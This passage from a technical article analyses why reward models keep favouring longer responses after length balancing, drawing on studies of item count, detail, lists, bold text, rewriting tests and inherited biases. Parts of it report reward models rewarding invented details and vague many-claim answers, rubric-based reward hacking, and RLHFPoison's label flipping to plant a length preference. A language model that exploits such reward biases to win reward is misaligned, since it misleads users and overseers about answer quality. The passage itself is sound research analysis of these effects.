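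Learning the penalty barely reduces the training loss. If all scores are equal, the average loss is 0.693. Learning item count lowers it to 0.611, and adding the penalty lowers it only to 0.607, so item count alone achieves about 95 percent of the possible reduction. Adding the penalty doesn't improve accuracy, because the model predicts that the response with more items wins either way. A developer who stops training when accuracy stops rising, as Singhal and colleagues did, could easily stop before the model has learned the penalty.

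The preference can also return when the fully fitted model scores new responses. In the balanced pairs, the longer response has more items 60 percent of the time. Suppose a language model writes new responses in which the longer one has more items 90 percent of the time, perhaps because it lengthens its answers mainly by adding items. The same reward model then gives the longer response an average chance of 62.5 percent (0.9 × 66.7 + 0.1 × 25). It ranks the longer response first in 90 percent of pairs, and the within-prompt correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A reward model that had also missed the penalty would give the longer response an average chance of 66 percent.

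Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between length and reward on newly generated responses, not on the balanced pairs. If length and other features were related differently in the two sets, that difference could have contributed to the correlation that remained on RLCD, but they didn't report this relationship for either set.

The 62.5 percent figure doesn't necessarily exaggerate what people want. If people judged the new responses as they judged the original 1,000 pairs, they would choose the longer one about 71 percent of the time. As with length itself, the labels don't show whether the extra items improve the answers or only make them look better.

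Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study the general problem in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. They call a variable, such as the background of an animal photo, a nuisance if its relationship to the label can change between training and use. They show that making the nuisance independent of the label in training is enough to protect a predictor from such a change if every feature reflects either the nuisance or the label, but not if some features mix the two. The best predictor on the balanced data can still use the mixed features, and when the relationship changes, it can do worse than a guess that ignores the input.

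In their simplest example, one feature is the label minus the nuisance and another is the label plus the nuisance, each with added noise. Adding the two features cancels the nuisance and leaves a feature that is safe to use. Their method first removes the dependence between nuisance and label by reweighting the data or generating new data. It then restricts the predictor to representations for which, once the representation is known, the nuisance gives no further information about the label. Length balancing corresponds only to the first step.

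Item count fails the second requirement in the worked example. In the balanced pairs, the response with more items wins 66.7 percent of the time when it is the longer one and 75 percent when it is the shorter one, so knowing the lengths still helps predict the winner. A developer could make the same comparison for any easily counted feature, but passing this test would not protect against every change. The guarantees of Puli and colleagues cover changes in how length relates to quality, while the shift from 60 to 90 percent changes how length relates to item count.

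### Opposite preferences that cancel

Balancing can also leave a length preference in place when opposite preferences cancel out in the totals. In another invented set of 1,000 pairs with a 20-token gap, half of the prompts ask for an explanation, and the longer response wins 80 percent of those pairs. The other half ask for a single fact, and the longer response wins 20 percent of those. Overall it wins half the time, so balancing discards nothing. A reward model that takes the prompt into account can learn both preferences in full. If 80 percent of the prompts it later scores ask for explanations, it will give the longer response an average 68 percent chance of winning.

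Something similar could happen in a dataset that includes both harmful requests and requests for help. The reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on harmlessness labels favored shorter responses, unlike their ordinary helpfulness models. In the right proportions, the two kinds of pairs would look length-balanced when combined.

These opposite preferences may be what users want, but a total of 50 percent is not evidence that length has no influence. The within-prompt length correlation can hide the same pattern because it is an average over prompts, so positive values for explanations can cancel negative values for facts. The pattern would be visible only in separate figures for each kind of prompt.

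Length and reward can still be correlated within prompts when their pooled correlation is close to zero. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to the scores of five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average absolute value of the pooled length correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Yet within prompts, the four strongest models ended with negative correlations. On grade-school mathematics problems, all five ended with positive correlations.

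When length preferences differ between kinds of prompt but don't fully cancel, balancing shifts them all by the same amount in log-odds. The numbers in the worked example show this if we replace "more items" with explanations and "fewer items" with single facts. The longer response's win rate falls from 75 to 66.7 percent on explanations and from 33.3 to 25 percent on facts. The balanced data therefore still favors long explanations, and it favors short factual answers more strongly than before.

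### General results on the limits of balancing

Researchers found similar problems earlier in text classification datasets. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a toy example with four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but every two-word phrase does. A model could memorize the phrases and then misjudge "not very good". Preventing this would require balancing combinations of words too, but balancing every combination, up to the length of the longest text, would leave nothing in the dataset to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing between these extremes would be useful.

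Their argument needs some adjustment for preference pairs, because swapping the two responses reverses the label and every difference between the responses. If each pair differs in both length and item count, and the longer response and the response with more items each win half of all pairs, then the longer response must also win half of the pairs in each row of the worked example. So, unlike two words, two response features can't predict the winner together if neither does alone. A prompt feature and a response feature can, because the prompt feature stays the same when the responses swap places. In the example with explanations and facts, neither the kind of prompt nor the length predicts the winner alone, but together they do. Combinations of three response features can also remain predictive.

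To balance the original 1,000 pairs on both length and item count, a developer would have to equalize wins and losses in each row. That would keep 560 pairs and remove all the evidence from item count. If people had good reasons to prefer more items, the reward model could no longer learn that preference from the data.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that removing every such correlation would be undesirable, because language is often ambiguous and a competent reader needs reasonable default assumptions, for example, that a person who receives a gift is happy. For a reward model, a comparable default might be that a fuller answer is better when the prompt doesn't ask for a short one. Schwartz and Stanovsky still consider balancing useful for reducing some spurious correlations.

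Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, take nearly the opposite position. They treat every underlying feature that depends on a chosen bias, such as length, as spurious, and train the reward model on the features that are independent of it. This would exclude item count wherever it depends on length, even if people value it. The choice between the two approaches depends on whether a developer considers features such as detail part of the bias or part of the quality. The paper also lists length-balanced datasets among the targeted fixes that may lack formal guarantees.

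Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) set the strictest standard for balance in *Competency Problems*. They argue that no single feature in a test of language understanding should predict the label, not even the word "amazing" in a film review. In their model of how bias enters a dataset, the person building it draws examples from an unbiased source. Whenever a certain feature appears with a certain label, that person rejects the example with probability r and draws another. Among the kept examples that contain the feature, the share with the other label is then 1 / (2 − r). If r is one-third, the share is 60 percent, the same imbalance as in the worked example.

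The share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the bias. It makes smaller imbalances easier to detect, and perhaps easier to learn. Gardner and colleagues tested how much single words influenced two trained classifiers. On a large dataset, the words most strongly associated with a label raised its predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than weakly associated words did. On a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points. They attribute this smaller difference mainly to the smaller amount of data.

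The same reasoning applies to preference pairs, where collecting more pairs from the same annotators would preserve the imbalance in item count. The proposed statistical test, which compares each feature's win rate with 50 percent, also applies. In the balanced example, the response with more items wins 70 percent of 800 pairs, about 11 standard errors above chance. A developer who tested only length would miss this imbalance. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes the same weakness in evaluations of such remedies. The usual tests show that a model avoids a known shortcut, but not that it now relies on meaningful features.

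Their standard itself is harder to apply to reward models. It suits a test of whether a machine understands language, but a reward model has to predict what people prefer, and people can legitimately prefer a response for a single feature.

The clearest experiment on removing one of several shortcuts used images. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) trained networks to distinguish urban from country cars. In training, the background matched the type of car 95 percent of the time, and so did an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. They then subsampled the training images using only the background labels. The table gives accuracy on three groups of test images, calculated from the accuracy gaps in the paper.

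| Misleading cue in the test image | Ordinary training | Background balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 83.2% | 93.9% |
| Object only | 86.5% | 56.2% |
| Both | 29.3% | 56.8% |

Balancing removed the influence of the background but made the network much worse on images where only the object was misleading. Li and colleagues describe this as amplifying the other shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the network may have relied on the object as much as before and only lost the background's help. The last two rows are consistent with this. Before balancing, a helpful background corrected many of the errors that the object caused. After balancing, accuracy with a misleading object was about 56 percent whatever the background.

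Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves that in a simple linear model whose cues are independent given the label, making one cue uninformative reduces its weight to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. Accuracy can fall on some groups of examples because they lose the accidental help of the removed cue, but accuracy on the worst group never falls. In simulations with logistic regression, the theory correctly predicted the direction of 99.4 percent of accuracy changes.

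Most of this carries over to length balancing. In the worked example, the weight on item count is 0.90 both before and after balancing, so errors involving items can increase without the reward model relying more on items. A good long answer with few items loses the small length bonus that had partly made up for the missing items. Here, though, length and item count aren't independent given the label, so the weight on length falls below zero instead of stopping at zero. For corrections that subtract a linear length term from the scores, Lamparth and colleagues prove a related result, that the score's linear dependence on every other measured feature stays exactly the same on the data used to estimate the correction.

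Balancing can change the weights if the model is too simple to represent the true log-odds. Fithian and Hastie illustrate this with a fictitious disease. Eating oatmeal raises the risk for people with a family history of the disease and lowers it for everyone else, but the regression allows only one effect of oatmeal for both groups. It estimates a harmful effect (a coefficient of 1.4) when fitted to the full population, but a protective one (−0.83) when fitted to a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, because the sampling gives more influence to people without a family history. A reward model is far more flexible than this regression, but if it hasn't learned that extra items help on some prompts and hurt on others, balancing could raise or lower the weight it gives to items.

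## Detail, item count and structure as carriers of the preference

Length balancing leaves the evidence from detail, list items and structure in the data, as the log-odds identity shows. Only experiments can show whether reward models use that evidence to favor longer responses. In several experiments, reward models gave higher scores to lists, bold text or invented detail even when length barely changed. However, none of these experiments involved training a reward model on length-balanced pairs, so they provide only indirect evidence about the reliance on length that remains after balancing.

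### Direct and carried effects

Suppose a rewrite lengthens a response from ℓ to ℓ′ words and changes its content from c to c′, where content includes layout as well as information. The change in score has two parts:

r(ℓ′, c′) − r(ℓ, c) = [r(ℓ′, c) − r(ℓ, c)] + [r(ℓ′, c′) − r(ℓ′, c)].

The first bracket is the direct effect of length, the change in score when a response gains words but no content. The second is the carried effect, the change in score when the content grows while the length stays at its new value.

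Separating the direct effect of length from the effect carried by item count takes three versions of a response. Suppose a 40-word answer with two list items scores 1.0. Padding it to 60 words lowers the score to 0.8, and replacing the padding with a third item of the same length raises it to 1.7. The direct effect is −0.2 and the carried effect is 0.9, so the longer answer gains 0.7 even though the reward model penalizes the extra words.

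These weights come from the earlier worked example. In its balanced pairs, the longer response has more items 60 percent of the time, so the effect carried by item count averages 0.18 and nearly cancels the direct effect. In the newly written responses, the longer one has more items 90 percent of the time, so this effect averages 0.72, while the direct effect is unchanged.

Showing that a feature carries the preference therefore requires evidence that the score changes with the feature when length is fixed and that, in the set being scored, longer responses have more of the feature. Most of the experiments address only the first requirement.

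The split also depends on which content the researcher holds fixed. If a 40-word answer with three items scored 2.1, the direct effect measured on three-item answers would be −0.4 instead of −0.2, and the carried effect would be 1.1, but the total would still be 0.7. No rewrite can hold everything fixed, because padding always lowers the information per word, which may also affect the score.

### What rewriting tests measure

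The easiest way to estimate the effect of length is to compare the average scores of long and short responses in an existing collection. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, call this the naive method because it also counts the effect of anything else that differs between the two groups. They instead have GPT-4o rewrite each response. For length, they tell it to make the answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else."

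GPT-4o doesn't follow that instruction exactly. For example, it fixes typos whether it is lengthening or shortening a response. Comparing an original with its rewrite would therefore mix the effect of length with that of tidier text.

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) deals with this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o lengthens a short answer, then shortens the result. RATE compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original's. Typos are corrected in both rewrites, so the effect of the correction on the score cancels out.

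The estimated effect of length can depend heavily on which texts are compared. One sample in the paper is an untidy forum answer listing the advantages of solid-state drives. ArmoRM, an open reward model, gave the original 0.134, a longer rewrite 0.174 and a shortened version of that rewrite 0.163. Lengthening seems to add 0.040 when the longer rewrite is compared with the original, but only about 0.01 when it is compared with its shortened version, so about three-quarters of the apparent gain came from other changes.

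The paper prints eight randomly chosen samples from this forum dataset. Between an original and its rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight, by an average of 0.019. Between the two rewrites, it scores higher in five, and the average lead is 0.002. Eight samples are too few to estimate the effect of length, but they show how much rewriting errors can distort such an estimate.

Reber and colleagues tested the method in cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In one, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. A review's first letter should not affect its reward score, yet under both the naive method and the single rewrite, starting with a vowel appeared to lower the score, and the estimated penalty grew with the number of typos. The double rewrite's estimate stayed close to zero.

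Another test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and varied the share of long reviews among the positive ones from 50 to 100 percent. The naive estimate of length's effect rose with that share, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

RATE provably gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes in a rewrite must not depend on its direction, and their effect on the score must simply add to that of the target feature. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A language model usually lengthens an answer by adding explanation and shortens it by removing explanation, so the change in explanation doesn't cancel. In the solid-state drive sample, the longer rewrite expands bare bullet points into explanations. RATE's length estimate is therefore closer to the total effect of one way of lengthening a response than to the direct effect of length.

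The naive method gave much larger length effects than RATE for the leading open reward models in the study. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation, meaning that longer responses in ordinary collections may score higher mostly because they differ from shorter ones in other ways. That fits the carried-effect explanation but doesn't identify the features responsible.

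*One Bias After Another* comes closer to isolating the direct effect of length by padding correct solutions to grade-school math problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words before padding and 477 after, while the incorrect solutions they were compared with averaged 184. An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, picked the concise correct solutions no more often than chance but picked the padded ones at a high rate.

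The newer reward models that penalized wordy solutions were trained on data that their developers had curated to eliminate a preference for wordiness. They are therefore the closest available comparison to reward models trained on length-balanced pairs. The penalty resembles the negative direct effect in the worked example, but the curation may have produced it differently, for instance by including many pairs in which the wordier response lost.

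### Detail and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. They model an answer's perceived quality as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure as its conditional entropy given the instruction. Repeating a sentence makes an answer longer without adding to its information mass.

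Most of their experiments used GPT-4 as both writer and judge. They changed its prompt, then had it compare the new answers with its ordinary answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50 percent, meaning GPT-4 preferred the ordinary answers. It also preferred them to answers filled with broad, unrelated details, even though the two had similar information mass.

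They then asked for concise or detailed answers and had GPT-4 and people compare these with ordinary ones. They repeated the comparison with reference answers of similar length, grouped into 200-word bands.

| Answers compared with the reference | GPT-4 win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Concise, ordinary reference | 16.0% | 10.8% |
| Concise, length-matched reference | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed, ordinary reference | 65.8% | 61.6% |
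| Detailed, length-matched reference | 55.4% | 56.0% |

Matching the lengths brought every win rate closer to 50 percent. The judges may have been responding to the extra information that a longer reference usually contains, rather than to length itself. The bands are also wide enough that a concise answer could still be much shorter than its reference.

The same paper scored concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten existing reward models. All ten gave concise answers the lowest average score and detailed answers the highest. For nine of them, the gap between concise and ordinary answers was larger than the gap between ordinary and detailed ones.

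FsfairX, an open reward model built on Llama 3, gave average scores of −1.40, 1.83 and 2.68, so the second increase in detail raised the score less than the first. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap the size of the first means the higher-scoring response has a 96 percent chance of being preferred, compared with 70 percent for the second.

Hu and colleagues describe this result as length bias in the reward models. However, the detailed answers had both more words and more information, so the scores don't show whether the models favored length itself or the added information. Reward-model scores for the answers that repeated the same text three times would have helped distinguish the two, but the reported results for those answers come only from language-model judges. Hu and colleagues also didn't train any of the ten reward models on length-balanced data.

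Two other studies looked for such preferences without choosing the feature in advance. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, tested them with counterfactual rewrites and kept six candidate biases, including a preference for redundant elaboration. This suggests that some reward models favor text that looks fuller without being more informative, but 50 pairs can't establish how common the preference is.

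*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) audited a leading reward model and found that it favored rewrites with invented supporting details. The rewrites were no longer than the originals, so length can't explain the preference. This is the clearest evidence that apparent detail can raise a score by itself. But the study did not compare versions of the model trained with and without length balancing.

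### Lists, bold text and the number of claims

Formatting is easier to isolate than detail because a researcher can remove it without changing the words. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected responses containing a pattern such as a list or bold text and made a second version of each with only that pattern removed. They made 200 pairs per pattern, using prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two language models' answers. The table shows how often each preference model favored the formatted version, with ties counted as half a win.

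| Preference model | List favored | Bold text favored |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 68.5% | 95.5% |
| OffsetBias | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| ArmoRM | 50.5% | 98.0% |
| Pairwise model based on Llama 3 | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| Skywork-Critic | 88.8% | 99.3% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.8% | 89.5% |

Bold text adds only a few characters and no words, so a direct effect of length can't explain why reward models favor or disfavor it. Formatting preferences also vary considerably between models. ArmoRM almost always favored bold text but showed no preference for or against lists, while Zephyr-Beta somewhat disfavored bold text. The feature that accounts for a length preference in one reward model may therefore have no effect in another.

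OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX fine-tuned on data meant to reduce several biases, including length bias. After the fine-tuning, the preference for bold text fell, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 percent, an increase of nearly four standard errors with 200 pairs per model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining format preferences to OffsetBias's developers not having considered format.

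Reber and colleagues tested the same two reward models and found that OffsetBias reduced length bias less than the naive method suggested. Together, the two studies show that a preference for structure can persist or even grow after length bias is reduced. They don't test length balancing, however, because OffsetBias used a different kind of data edit.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many examples it takes to teach a preference for formatting. They removed every response with a list or bold text from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labeled by GPT-4, then added a few pairs in which the chosen response had the formatting and the rejected one did not. They trained reward models on the modified dataset and tested them on the 200 pairs per pattern.

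Without added list pairs, the reward model favored lists 51 percent of the time. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14 percent of the dataset raised this to 71.5 percent, and adding 0.7 percent raised it to 77.5 percent. For bold text, adding 0.7 percent raised the figure from 57.5 to 88 percent. The researchers didn't balance the dataset by length in any of these runs.

A reward model can therefore learn a preference for structure from very few pairs. Length balancing usually leaves many more pairs in which only one response has a list, but these give a less clear signal because their responses also differ in many other ways, whereas those in the added pairs differed only in formatting.

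Bharadwaj and colleagues compared structure and wordiness using four reward models and three proprietary language models acting as judges. The reward models all used Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, with no length balancing reported. For each feature, they used RATE's double-rewriting method to produce pairs from 100 questions. They report an 89.5 percent preference for the version with a list and 60.1 percent for the wordier version.

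These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because there is no clear way to equate a number of extra words with one list. But a list adds little length, and responses with a list still won far more often than responses with extra words. If the more structured responses in a set also tend to be longer, the preference for structure could explain much of the correlation between length and score.

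The study also examined vagueness, which separates the number of claims from the amount of detail. The sample question is about the health benefits of exercise. The specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer makes more claims, but each is less informative, saying that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being.

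The reward models favored the vague version more often than people did, and their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. This suggests that reward models may give more weight to the number of points an answer makes than to its depth. An answer that lists more benefits makes more points and is usually longer, even if it explains none of them.

### Which features could explain the balancing results

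A feature can sustain the preference for longer responses only if it is common enough in the data. Zhang and colleagues counted lists and bold text in several datasets. In one, which has 700,000 pairs drawn partly from Anthropic's dialogue data, 15 percent of preferred responses had a list and 2.4 percent had bold text. In comparisons from AlpacaEval, the figures were 62 and 43 percent.

Lists and bold text are therefore unlikely to explain the length preference that remained on RLCD after balancing. Its prompts come from the same dialogue data, and its very short responses leave little room for structure. Completeness or the number of claims is a more plausible explanation there. Structure could explain more of the preference in more recent chat responses, which use much more formatting.

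In the larger collection, preferred responses averaged 167 words and the others averaged 140. Lists appeared in 15 percent of preferred responses and 11 percent of the others. These differences are consistent with lists and length increasing together, but they don't prove it, because people could favor each for separate reasons. A direct test would compare the number of lists in longer and shorter responses to the same prompt.

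Some features that add words lower the score. *One Bias After Another* added an expression of uncertainty, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think," before the correct answer to a question. The answer was still correct, but the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. Because hedging makes a response longer, a penalty on hedging favors shorter responses.

A reward model that favors agreement with the user may also favor shorter responses on some prompts. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the prompt and the language model.

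The correlation between reward and length combines the effects of all these features. If a change to the training data weakens the preference for direct, unhedged answers, the correlation could rise even though the reward model's response to word count has not changed.

### Rubrics that reward longer responses

Rubric rewards can favor longer responses even though they use no preference pairs. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "names the process that makes the sky blue," and a language model checks which of them a response meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that longer responses more often meet criteria that require something to be present.

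Probability explains part of this. Suppose each statement in a response has a 10 percent chance of meeting a particular criterion. A response with five statements has a 41 percent chance of meeting it, and one with ten has a 65 percent chance. Longer responses are also more likely to fail criteria that forbid something, such as false claims, because each additional statement could break the rule. A rubric will therefore tend to favor longer responses if most of its criteria ask for something to be present.

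Length balancing can't remove this preference because there are no training pairs to balance. The preference comes entirely from content, so the score doesn't need to include length. This supports the general mechanism, but not the claim that a reward model trained on preference pairs learns something similar.

### When a preference for detail is deserved

Detail often makes an answer better, so removing a preference for it may be a mistake. The experiment by Hu and colleagues gives this objection some support. Both people and GPT-4 rarely preferred concise answers to ordinary ones. A standard correction for the estimated influence of length raised GPT-4's win rate for the concise answers from 16 to 35.2 percent, much further from the rate at which people chose them. At least on these prompts, people preferred fuller answers, and the correction removed part of that preference from GPT-4's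 results.

The same paper gives an example of unwarranted length, in which the prompt asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred a long, repetitive answer about the importance of context, while people preferred a much shorter one that made a similar point. When the reference answer was about as long as the repetitive one, GPT-4 and people agreed.

Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if the true quality of a response doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are known. By this definition, length is spurious if it helps only by leaving room for useful detail, but the detail itself isn't spurious if it makes answers better. They note that preference data alone can't fully settle which features are spurious, and that finer distinctions require interventions, reliable measures of quality or further assumptions.

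Adding repeated or invented detail to an answer is a useful intervention. For example, a researcher could add one of three sentences of about the same length to the earlier answer that explains the blue sky by Rayleigh scattering.

| Added sentence | New information | True |
|---|---|---|
| Blue light scatters more than red light, as already explained. | No | Yes |
| NASA first measured this effect in 1931. | Apparently | No |
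| Nitrogen and oxygen make up about 99 percent of dry air. | Yes | Yes |

NASA was founded in 1958, so the second sentence is false. A reward model that gives all three sentences the same bonus is responding to length or to something else they share. If it rewards the last two but not the first, it is responding to apparent detail, whether or not the detail is true. If it rewards only the last, its preference for detail is at least sensitive to truth. Even then, the bonus is fully deserved only if the sentence is useful to the reader, and someone who asked for a single sentence may not want it.

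Existing evidence covers parts of this test, but with different models. GPT-4 marked down answers that repeated the same text, while *RewardExplainer* listed redundant elaboration among the possible biases of RM-Mistral-7B. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found in their audit that a leading reward model favored invented details, so at least some of that model's preference for detail is undeserved.

The finding doesn't mean the reward model would score a false detail as highly as a true one, and it doesn't explain why the model favored invented detail. A reward model can't look anything up when it scores a response, so it may lack the knowledge to recognize an invented fact. It may also have learned the preference from people who didn't check the facts, in which case it would be accurately reproducing mistaken labels.

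Comparing reward models with people helps separate these explanations. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of the pairs that tested list formatting. They had apparently learned a preference that people share, whether or not lists make the answers better. They disagreed with people much more often about vague answers, which suggests that they had exaggerated a preference or learned it from something other than human judgments of vagueness.

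Each of these human judgments is based on three people's votes, and most of the participants were crowdworkers who spent about three or four minutes on each task. They could easily see whether an answer had a list but may not have had time to check unfamiliar facts. Testing whether a preference for detail is justified therefore requires prompts whose answers researchers can verify, such as the mathematics problems in *One Bias After Another*.

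The missing experiment would apply this test to two reward models, one trained on all the pairs in a dataset and one on only the length-balanced pairs. RLCD would be a good dataset to start with because balancing left most of its length correlation intact. If the balanced model still rewarded repeated sentences, the remaining preference would be at least partly a direct effect of length. If it rewarded true and invented details but not repetition, the preference would come from apparent detail, and better fact-checking of the training labels might reduce it more than further balancing would.

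## Explanations that do not need a correlated feature

A reward model might still favor longer responses after balancing even if detail, completeness and structure played no part. A few easy pairs could have too much influence on training, balancing could leave a small imbalance, the reward model could inherit the preference from the language model it started as, or training could end too early.

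Easy pairs, a leftover imbalance or an inherited preference would make the score depend on length itself, so padding a response with empty words should raise its score. If a correlated feature is responsible, padding should leave the score unchanged or lower it. The published balancing experiments don't test the effect of padding.

The nearest evidence comes from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer reward models that penalized padded math solutions in *One Bias After Another*. On the varied responses in RewardBench 2, however, its scores rise with length (rank correlation 0.267). A feature correlated with length would produce both results, although the correlation is pooled across prompts and the two tests use different kinds of text.

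### A few easy pairs

To learn why length bias can survive balancing, Singhal and colleagues studied how a reward model's predictions develop during training. They trained reward models for five passes over the data and calculated each pair's average confidence, the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. They then grouped the pairs by confidence and measured length-heuristic accuracy in each group.

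Most pairs had an average confidence near zero, so the model had barely learned to tell the two responses apart. When it was confident, it usually favored the longer response, whether or not that was the chosen one. Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models may rely too heavily on a small set of easy pairs in which the longer response wins.

The pattern shows that the reward models relied on length, but not why. If a score depended only on length, every confident prediction would favor the longer response, whatever caused the dependence. A score that depended on completeness would produce a less distinct version of the same pattern, because complete answers tend to be longer. The analysis also appears to have used the original pairs, not the balanced ones.

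Under the Bradley–Terry loss, easy pairs lose influence as the model learns them. The gradient of a pair's loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the actual choice. This magnitude is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 points and 0.95 when it trails by 3. Easy pairs can still determine the direction of early training if their gradients point the same way while those of the harder pairs cancel out.

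On balanced pairs, length can't be the signal that the easy pairs share. When all scores are equal, the push on a length weight is half the difference between the total length gap in pairs that the longer response won and the total in pairs that it lost. This is zero if longer and shorter responses win equally often at every gap, because each pair that raises the weight is offset by another that lowers it by the same amount. The easy pairs could matter only if something else set them apart, such as completeness, but that explanation again depends on a correlated feature.

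In an appendix, Singhal and colleagues plotted the reward model's average confidence on each RLCD pair against how much that confidence varied during training. They then removed the pairs in the central slice of the plot and trained on the rest, and the new plot had the same shape. They take this as a sign that the small amount of remaining data intrinsically tends to produce a strong length correlation. When they instead removed the easy pairs at the top, the plot became more concentrated at low variance, like the one for WebGPT, the dataset where confidence followed length most closely.

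These plots show confidence, not length, so they support the conclusion only indirectly. The correlation after confidence-based truncation is more direct evidence. If easy pairs caused the length preference, dropping them should have removed most of it, but on RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.57. Even this result is hard to interpret, because the paper describes the remaining pairs as low-confidence, but its thresholds, read literally, select no pairs.

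A clearer test would compare removing the easy pairs from the balanced data with removing the same number of pairs at random. If easy pairs are responsible for the length correlation, only removing them should sharply reduce it. If completeness is responsible, neither removal should have much effect, provided that completeness predicts the winner equally well in the remaining pairs.

### A small leftover imbalance

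Zhang and colleagues showed that a reward model can learn a formatting preference from very little data. They added a few biased pairs to a dataset without lists or bold text. The table gives their fuller results and converts the percentages into approximate numbers of added pairs, based on a dataset of about 71,600. The last two columns show how often the reward model preferred a formatted response to an otherwise identical one.

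| Added pairs | Lists favored | Bold text favored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 100 (0.14%) | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 250 (0.35%) | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 500 (0.70%) | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1,000 (1.40%) | 79.5% | not tested |

The first 100 list pairs had more effect than the next 900, even though training made only one pass through the data. If length worked the same way, balancing would have to be almost perfect to prevent a length bias.

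There is reason to doubt that it does. The test responses differed only in formatting, so even a tiny bonus for lists would decide the winner. The percentages show how often the bonus was positive, not how large it was. This may also help explain why Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the reward models they tested favored lists much more consistently than the training labels did. They describe such results as ordinary training magnifying subtle patterns in the data.

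The researchers had also removed every pair that favored responses without lists, so nothing in the data offset the added pairs. Length, by contrast, differs in almost every pair. Adding 100 pairs in which the longer response wins to 71,600 balanced pairs would raise its win rate from 50 to only 50.07 percent.

An experiment on length fits this reasoning. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) changed some labels in a safety dataset to wrongly favor the longer response. Changing 1 percent of the labels didn't make the resulting policy's answers longer; that took at least 3 percent. With 5 percent changed, the share of test pairs in which the reward model favored the longer response rose from 41.5 percent to between 46 and 50 percent, depending on which labels were changed. That is a modest shift for data far more biased than Zhang and colleagues used, although shorter answers often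 win in safety data, which may have made a preference for length harder to teach.

The imbalance within a 10-token step is probably small too. Suppose that before balancing, the longer response wins 60 percent of pairs with an 11-token gap and 64 percent of pairs with a 19-token gap, with equally many pairs of each. Balancing the two groups together leaves win rates of about 48 and 52 percent, so the longer response still wins slightly more often when the gap is larger. The remaining imbalance would be larger if the win rate depended much more strongly on the gap.

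Balancing length in finer steps, as suggested earlier for RLCD, should reduce the length preference if hidden imbalance causes it but have little effect if completeness does.

### A preference inherited from the starting model

To turn a pretrained or instruction-tuned language model into a reward model, developers add a new layer that outputs a score. Bu and colleagues, for example, give this layer random weights, so its first scores are arbitrary. But the layer computes scores from internal features that come from the starting model, and these features may make some preferences easier to learn than others.

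*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports clear evidence of inherited preferences, though not for length. The researchers gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer. Reward models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", relatively high, while those based on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The probabilities that the starting language models gave these words differed in the same way.

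To rule out differences in training, the researchers built reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 pairs from Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, the gap between the two was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed, and then stabilized about a third of the way through training without closing. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed the difference, but reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after the same number of pairs.

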